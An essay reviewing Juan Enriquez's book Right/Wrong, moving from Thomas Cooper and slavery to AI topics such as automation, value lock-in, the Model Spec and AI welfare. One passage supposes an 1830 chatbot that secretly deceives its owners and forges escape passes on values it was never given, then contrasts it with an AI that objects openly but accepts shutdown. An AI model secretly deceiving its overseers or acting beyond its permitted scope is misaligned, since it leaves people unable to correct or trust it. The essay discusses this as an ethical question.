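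This is a good answer about blame, but the objection was also about belief. A person can be sure that a practice is wrong and still be slow to condemn everyone who takes part in it. Enriquez seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of a "surplus of Avenging Angels" and a shortage of Gandhis, a line the same site's readers picked out. Gandhi had no doubt that British rule in India was wrong, but he refused to hate the British. The abolitionists would be no problem for Enriquez if he asked only for this kind of restraint, but he also asks people to give up certainty about what is right.

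Enriquez's best example is Thomas Cooper, who ran what is now the University of South Carolina. Enriquez imagines a young man arriving there in about 1830 or 1840, after his preacher, doctor and parents have all taught him that slavery is natural. Cooper teaches him the same. Enriquez is lenient toward the student but not toward Cooper, who had been an abolitionist in Britain and "should have known better".

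The details of the story are loose. Cooper gave up the presidency in 1833 and died in 1839, before the doctor, J. Marion Sims, did his notorious experiments on enslaved women in Alabama in the 1840s. But Sims had been a student at the college under Cooper, which fits Enriquez's point about teachers well.

The main claim is accurate. Dickinson College's *Thomas Cooper*, a profile of its former professor, records that Cooper published letters against the slave trade in 1787. In South Carolina he became a slaveholder and one of the most influential defenders of slavery. In 1826 he wrote that emancipation would turn slaves into "idle and useless vagabonds, and thieves".

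Comparing Cooper with his predecessor, which Enriquez does not do, strengthens the case against him. *Looking for Jack* (Horn, 2020) recounts that the college's previous chemistry professor, Edward Smith, relied heavily on the skill of an enslaved laboratory assistant called Jack. Smith resigned in 1819 because he had developed an aversion to slavery. Cooper took over the post and the assistant, called Jack idle and dishonest, and in April 1821 asked the trustees for permission to punish him physically. Jack died within a year. Nobody knows the cause, and the historian Jill Found declines to assume a connection.

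Smith had persuaded the college to buy Jack and then left him there, so he was no hero. Still, he did the same job as Cooper in the same town and came to the opposite conclusion, so we can't excuse Cooper by saying that no one in his position could have seen the problem. The enslaved people on campus were also part of the context, though people who excuse someone as a man of his time are usually thinking of the opinions of the free people around him.

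Cooper is also an awkward example for Enriquez. He lived among people who disagreed with him, questioned his old certainty and changed his mind, roughly as Enriquez recommends, but he ended up defending slavery. He gained from the change, both as a slaveholder and as the head of a college that served slaveholding families. Openness to correction is therefore not enough, and people also have to be especially suspicious of a new opinion that benefits them.

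Enriquez said that no library at the university should carry Cooper's name, and a campus committee soon agreed. The University of South Carolina's *Names on the Landscape Subcommittee Final Report* recommended removing eleven of the fourteen names reviewed, including Cooper's and Sims's. The committee did not treat all slaveholders alike, since it kept the name of Francis Lieber, who owned slaves in South Carolina but later wrote the Union army's code of war. University leaders replied in a *Letter about the Presidential Commission on University History Report* (2021) that state law prevented them from changing the names. The building was still the Thomas Cooper Library in December 2025, when trustees approved a $65 million phase of its renovation, according to the university's *Library renovation plans get formal approval* (2026).

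Enriquez is not always tentative about his own judgments. Right after discussing Cooper, he asked why Americans had tolerated "putting kids in cages". He called the deliberate separation of migrant children from their parents a crime against humanity and compared it to what the Argentine, Brazilian and Chilean juntas did. He showed no sign of thinking he might be wrong, and it is hard to see why he should have. The Golden Rule clearly condemns the policy, and the obvious alternative was not to separate the families. But then he should explain when certainty is allowed. His suggestion that fewer than 1% of people are "truly evil" does not explain this, because ordinary people carry out and vote for such policies.

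Enriquez has a further argument for leniency that does not depend on our being wrong about anything in particular. Historians know very little about Mozart or Elizabeth I compared with what future historians will learn about us from our posts, searches and card payments. If we teach our children to judge the dead harshly, he warns, they will judge us by the same rule and with far more evidence. This is a reasonable appeal to fairness, close to the Golden Rule applied across generations, though future people have no obligation to be lenient in return.

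### Reviews and readers

Few independent reviews of *Right/Wrong* exist. The fullest is Henrickson's *Juan Enriquez, Right/Wrong* (2022), in the journal Prometheus. Henrickson values Enriquez's point that people often choose what is cheap and convenient over what is ethical. She says people tend to overlook this, and wishes he had developed it further. She also praises his insistence in chapter 6 that "legal" does not mean "ethical", and finds his short discussion of the costs of climate change especially strong.

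Her complaints are mostly about execution. Enriquez jumps between topics "like a hare", rarely shows how he uses the scholarship he cites, and never makes clear who the book is for. The capitals read to her like yelling, and she was surprised by the many spelling and grammar mistakes in a book from MIT Press. She calls the book "[m]ore a stream of consciousness than a streamlined argument", though she would still assign selections to undergraduates alongside more thorough books.

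Henrickson makes two points that bear on humility. She thinks Enriquez sometimes loses the empathy he recommends, as in his attacks on Donald Trump and Mike Pence. She also likes his hope that opponents will argue heatedly and then go for a beer, but cannot see how he arrived at it. This second criticism is fair. The argument from past error shows that we are probably wrong about something, but Enriquez needs further premises to show that friendly debate is the best way to find out what, and he mostly takes them for granted. Henrickson may also make him sound more relativist than he is. She describes the book as an investigation of the "subjectivity of ethics", a view Enriquez says he rejects, though his loose use of "right" and "wrong" invites that reading.

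Wallach introduced the book at the Carnegie Council as "wonderful", informative and free of jargon, but later in the talk he wondered whether avoiding the language of ethics had helped. He agreed that such language does not produce answers the way an algorithm does, but said it can bring out considerations people want to include in their choices. The Cooper case supports his point, because philosophers routinely distinguish whether an act is wrong from how much the person who did it is to blame. With that distinction, Enriquez could have asked for mercy towards ancestors without seeming to ask readers to doubt that slavery was wrong.

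Berrett's (2021) review for the book-summary company Soundview, *Technology's Influence on Our Ethics*, is much warmer. Berrett calls the book "highly effective" and praises its humble approach to hard questions. He or she also says it is a "data-backed truth" that technology encourages ethical behaviour, a much stronger claim than the history of slavery or the polling on marriage can support. The MediaPost column *What Are The Ethical Implications Of Technology?* opens by calling Enriquez a genius, but its writer has known him for a long time.

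Penguin Random House's website carries praise from the geneticist George Church, the computer scientist Danny Hillis and others, but these are publisher's endorsements, not reviews. Ordinary readers were more divided. On Goodreads, the book averaged about 3.7 out of 5 from 145 ratings in February 2026, and seven of the 23 written reviews mention typos or poor editing.

### His investments

Henrickson notes that Enriquez works in venture capital but does not ask whether this affects his argument. Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, came closer by asking whether the businesses Enriquez invests in consider ethics when they develop new technologies. Enriquez replied that the more he learned about genomics, the more he felt he should think carefully about the "uses and abuses" of tools that change life and thought, and be clear about what he himself was going to do. He then described the book.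 He did not name a company, a rule his firm applies, or an investment he had turned down.

Enriquez's financial interest is a reason to check where he asks for humility, though it doesn't make his argument wrong, and he had been studying genomics since the early 1990s. When he discusses embryo editing or artificial wombs, he usually expects the people who object today to seem backward later, and their doubts could cost an investor money. The dangers he named to Wallach, autonomous and nuclear weapons, lie outside the fields his firm is known for. He did call the outrage over the gene-edited babies in China "justified", and he told Flatow that the ability to alter memories would bring perils as well as opportunities. But if confident people are often wrong, that applies as much to investors who are confident that a technology will win acceptance as to the people who want to stop it.

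## What the thesis means for AI and automation

*Right/Wrong* gives little space to artificial intelligence. According to the table of contents, the subject takes up about seven pages of the postscript, "Game Changers", starting on page 227. In the introduction, Enriquez names "humanity challenging artificial intelligence" among the good reasons to fear technology. AI also came up in Danaylov's (2020) interview with him, *Juan Enriquez on Right/Wrong*, as did the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow.

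Enriquez's clearest statements about AI and automation are warnings. When Wendell Wallach asked at the Carnegie Council which technologies worried Enriquez, he began with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He cited Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots should not hurt people, and said that we break it "at our peril" as we give weapons more autonomy. The rule works well as an aim but poorly as a guide to design, and many of Asimov's stories are about how such rules go wrong.

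Enriquez's own theory suggests a further reason to worry. A country that sends machines into battle risks fewer of its own soldiers, so autonomous weapons make it easier to use force. If norms change when technology makes an action easier, the norm most likely to weaken here is that a person must make the decision to kill.

At the same event, Kit McDonnell of the biotechnology company Enko Chem asked Enriquez to make the case for slowing technology down. Rioters had stormed the US Capitol that month with the help of communication apps. Enriquez thought people could slow technology in some fields and some countries, but he thought a worldwide moratorium on rapid communication technology would be very difficult. He was less troubled by disagreement than by people who use bots to create false voices and fake narratives "with no accountability", and he welcomed the lawsuits that voting-machine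 companies had brought over false claims. He said this almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and language models have since made convincing false voices far cheaper to produce. His doubt about a moratorium was about communication technology, so we can infer little from it about whether he thinks governments could halt the training of large AI models, which needs scarce chips and huge data centres.

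Enriquez has since helped write about AI in research. The *List of Retreatants* shows him at an online meeting in November 2023 and at a retreat in California the following February. These meetings led to *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, an editorial by Blau, Cerf and colleagues. Enriquez and his 23 co-authors ask scientists to disclose their use of AI, verify its output and label synthetic data so that nobody mistakes it for observation. They also want careful human oversight wherever AI helps decide on peer review, careers or funding. Korsen (2024) reported in *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* that they proposed a national council to keep the guidance up to date, which fits Enriquez's view that the rules keep changing.

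One request from Blau and colleagues resembles Enriquez's call for humility. They want a model to give a well-calibrated statement of confidence when nobody can verify its output. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence turn out to be right. Researchers can check this for factual questions, but they have no agreed list of correct answers to moral ones.

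An editorial with 24 signatories is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Enriquez also has a financial interest in the subject, since Leigh Bureau, his speakers' agency, says in *Juan Enriquez* that his firm invests in AI. The agency advertises a talk in which he extends the book's argument to generative AI and says that faster change calls for more "humility, forgiveness, and caution". In 2021 he had asked only for humility and forgiveness.

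### Jobs and generosity

Enriquez told Science Friday in 2021 that technology was displacing jobs "at an incredibly rapid rate". He also said it was concentrating wealth, because thirty young people could now build a company worth a billion dollars. But he thought the same wealth could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought that when there was plenty of wealth, as with food, the moral question became how to distribute it.

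Five years later, the evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither result fits rapid displacement across the whole workforce, but they suggest that employers may cut back on hiring before they dismiss anyone, in which case job applicants would lose out first.

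Automation could make a basic income affordable, but the taxes needed to fund it would be very large. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or around a tenth of national output. If automation raised output by a tenth, the government could cover the payments without making anyone poorer than before, but it would have to collect the entire gain in tax. Many taxpayers would get some of their own money back, so the real transfer would be smaller, but the owners of the machines would still have to give up much of their profit from them.

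Enriquez's five-point summary includes the idea that machines make generosity more affordable. For AI, this idea is most promising in the labour-heavy services where he expects costs to stay high. If AI tutors let a teacher on $40 an hour oversee ten lessons at once instead of giving one, the labour cost of each lesson falls from $40 to $4. The cost of legal advice could fall in a similar way. If Enriquez is right, people would then find it inexcusable to send a poor defendant to court without proper help, much as he expects them to condemn coal once solar power is cheap.

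AI could just as easily make it cheaper to guard prisoners and watch suspects, which would make mass imprisonment easier to sustain. The cotton gin similarly made slavery easier to sustain. Whether AI makes a society kinder therefore depends partly on which tasks it takes over first.

How wealth from AI is shared also depends on who holds power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and companies look after people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies most of the labour, that reason weakens. Workers who can threaten to strike have often won a share of new wealth, but the threat gives them little leverage if nobody needs to employ them. AI could make generosity cheaper for the rich but also less necessary. Enriquez is right that distribution becomes the moral question, but abundance doesn't settle how wealth will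 be distributed.

### An AI trained on the norms of 1830

Enriquez's imaginary student in South Carolina is also a good test case for the values we build into AI. Developers typically train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. If engineers in the state had built a chatbot this way in 1830, the text would have been local sermons, laws, newspapers and medical books, and the raters would have been respected citizens. The chatbot's answers to the student would have been much like Thomas Cooper's, and the raters would have scored them highly.

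Some of this error was avoidable at the time. Enslaved people made up about 54% of South Carolina's population in the 1830 census, so raters drawn only from free citizens would have left out the majority. There was also written dissent, such as the Black abolitionist David Walker's *Appeal*, published in Boston in 1829, which Southern officials tried to suppress. The engineers could have built a much better chatbot by including the people whom slavery harmed, without knowing anything about the future. Developers today can do the same, though this does not help with victims who cannot write or rate answers, such as animals.

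The greater danger is value lock-in, in which one period's values become fixed and hard to correct later. Cooper taught a limited number of students, and he eventually died. A student who arrived in 1818 could have learned chemistry from Edward Smith, who resigned the next year because of his aversion to slavery. A single chatbot could advise every student in the state, and its answers would appear in new sermons and newspapers, which engineers would then use to train the next version.

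A simple calculation shows how such a loop could work. Suppose 70% of people defend slavery and 30% oppose it, and that in each round a random fifth of the population adopts the view the chatbot gives. If the chatbot always gives the majority view, opposition falls from 30% to 24% after one round, to about 10% after five, and to about 3% after ten, even though nobody has offered a new argument for slavery. If the chatbot instead gave each view as often as people held it, the shares would stay at 70% and 30%.

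Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model, simulations with language models and records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of new versions. These drops are consistent with the models narrowing people's thinking, but a new version can also attract different users or different kinds of task. A narrower range of topics is also not the same as a false moral belief that people can no longer correct. The study makes lock-in a more plausible risk but doesn't show that it has happened.

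One remedy is to let the AI improve on the norms it learned, but we would need a reliable way to tell its moral insights from its moral errors, and if we had one, we would hardly need the machine's help. Suppose the chatbot of 1830 applies the Golden Rule consistently, recognises that slavery is wrong, and starts secretly forging travel passes for people who want to escape. Most of us would be glad. But its owners would see only a machine that deceives them and acts on values they never gave it, and they would see the same thing if it had reasoned its way to something monstrous. Cooper also reconsidered his values, and he went from opposing slavery to defending it.

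So each option carries a serious risk. An AI that only keeps our values may preserve our mistakes. If an AI freely revises those values, people may be unable to stop it when its revisions are bad. This second risk grows with the system's power, because a chatbot that forges passes can do far less damage than an AI that runs an army.

Some researchers hope to teach AI how moral change happens. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used nine centuries of historical text to build 18 language models that represent different periods. They set three challenges for alignment methods, which are ways of making AI act on human values. A method must keep up with values as they change, predict how they will change next, and manage how AI and human values influence each other. Researchers can then test a method on past changes in values before relying on it for future ones.

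The prediction task has the same problem as Enriquez's forecasts, since correctly predicting what people will believe is no reason to think they will be right. In 1830, someone looking at Britain and the northern United States could have predicted abolition. But in South Carolina the defence of slavery was growing bolder, so a system trained on local opinion might have predicted an even bolder defence. To pick the right trend, the engineers would have needed some idea of which direction was better.

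A more modest approach is to let an AI disagree openly while leaving people in control. The chatbot of 1830 could tell the student that slavery violates the Golden Rule, show him Walker's arguments and refuse to help draw up a bill of sale, but it would not lie to its owners or resist when they switched it off. This would at least present the abolitionist case to people who might never have heard it otherwise. But the enslaved would remain enslaved for as long as those in charge ignored the objection. In South Carolina, those in charge would have been slaveholders, who could also retrain the chatbot to stop raising the subject.

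OpenAI's current policy leans towards control. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and gives five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that, within firm limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight. The company also wants models to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

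In 1830, the outcome would have depended on whose intent and agency counted. A model faithful to the slaveholder would have served him in most things unless its developer had treated slavery as a harm serious enough to rule out, which a company in Charleston probably would not have done. OpenAI's approach has one advantage over a fixed code. The company publishes its principles and has just rewritten them, so outsiders can criticise them and later editors can correct them. That protects against lock-in only as long as critics can reach someone willing to listen. Evan Williams's advice to make society easier to reform is more useful here than Enriquez's call for humility, because it applies to institutions as well as attitudes.

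### Whether AI systems could be victims

Some researchers think that future generations may condemn how we treat AI systems. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents in a strong enough sense to have interests that matter for their own sake. They do not claim that any existing system is conscious. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence, and prepare policies for treating such systems with an appropriate level of concern.

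The argument relies on caution under uncertainty. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Sebo and Long suggest that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a being is conscious is enough to give its interests some weight. We already think this way about other risks, since few people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a bystander to save themselves a little time. But someone could accept the principle, put the chance at one in a million, and conclude that they owe a chatbot nothing. There is no agreed test to settle who is right. A chatbot's own answers are weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing and can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

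History gives some support to the worry. Slaveholders had a financial interest in believing that the people they exploited did not fully count, and an AI company has a similar interest in believing that its product is only a tool. But a company that sells AI companions can have the opposite incentive, since it may profit if its customers believe the companion loves them.

If Enriquez is right, concern for AI systems will spread first where people give up the least by acting on it. One small example is from August 2025, when Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, largely as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Few customers lose anything by this. A rule against deleting old models or running millions of copies at once would be a much harder test of that concern.

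Pope Leo XIV has warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). If an AI system were a legal person, a company might try to blame it for harm that the company's own decisions had caused. This is a strong objection to legal personhood but a weaker one to moral concern for AI systems, since many countries forbid cruelty to dogs and still hold owners responsible when their dogs bite someone.

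Enriquez also said on Science Friday that it was damaging for the Supreme Court to have given corporations some of the rights of people, because human beings have rights "in and of themselves". He was not talking about AI. A corporation has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, so the comparison would fail if an AI system turned out to be able to suffer. His Golden Rule, which he expects to cover more and more "others", would then be a reason to include the AI system.
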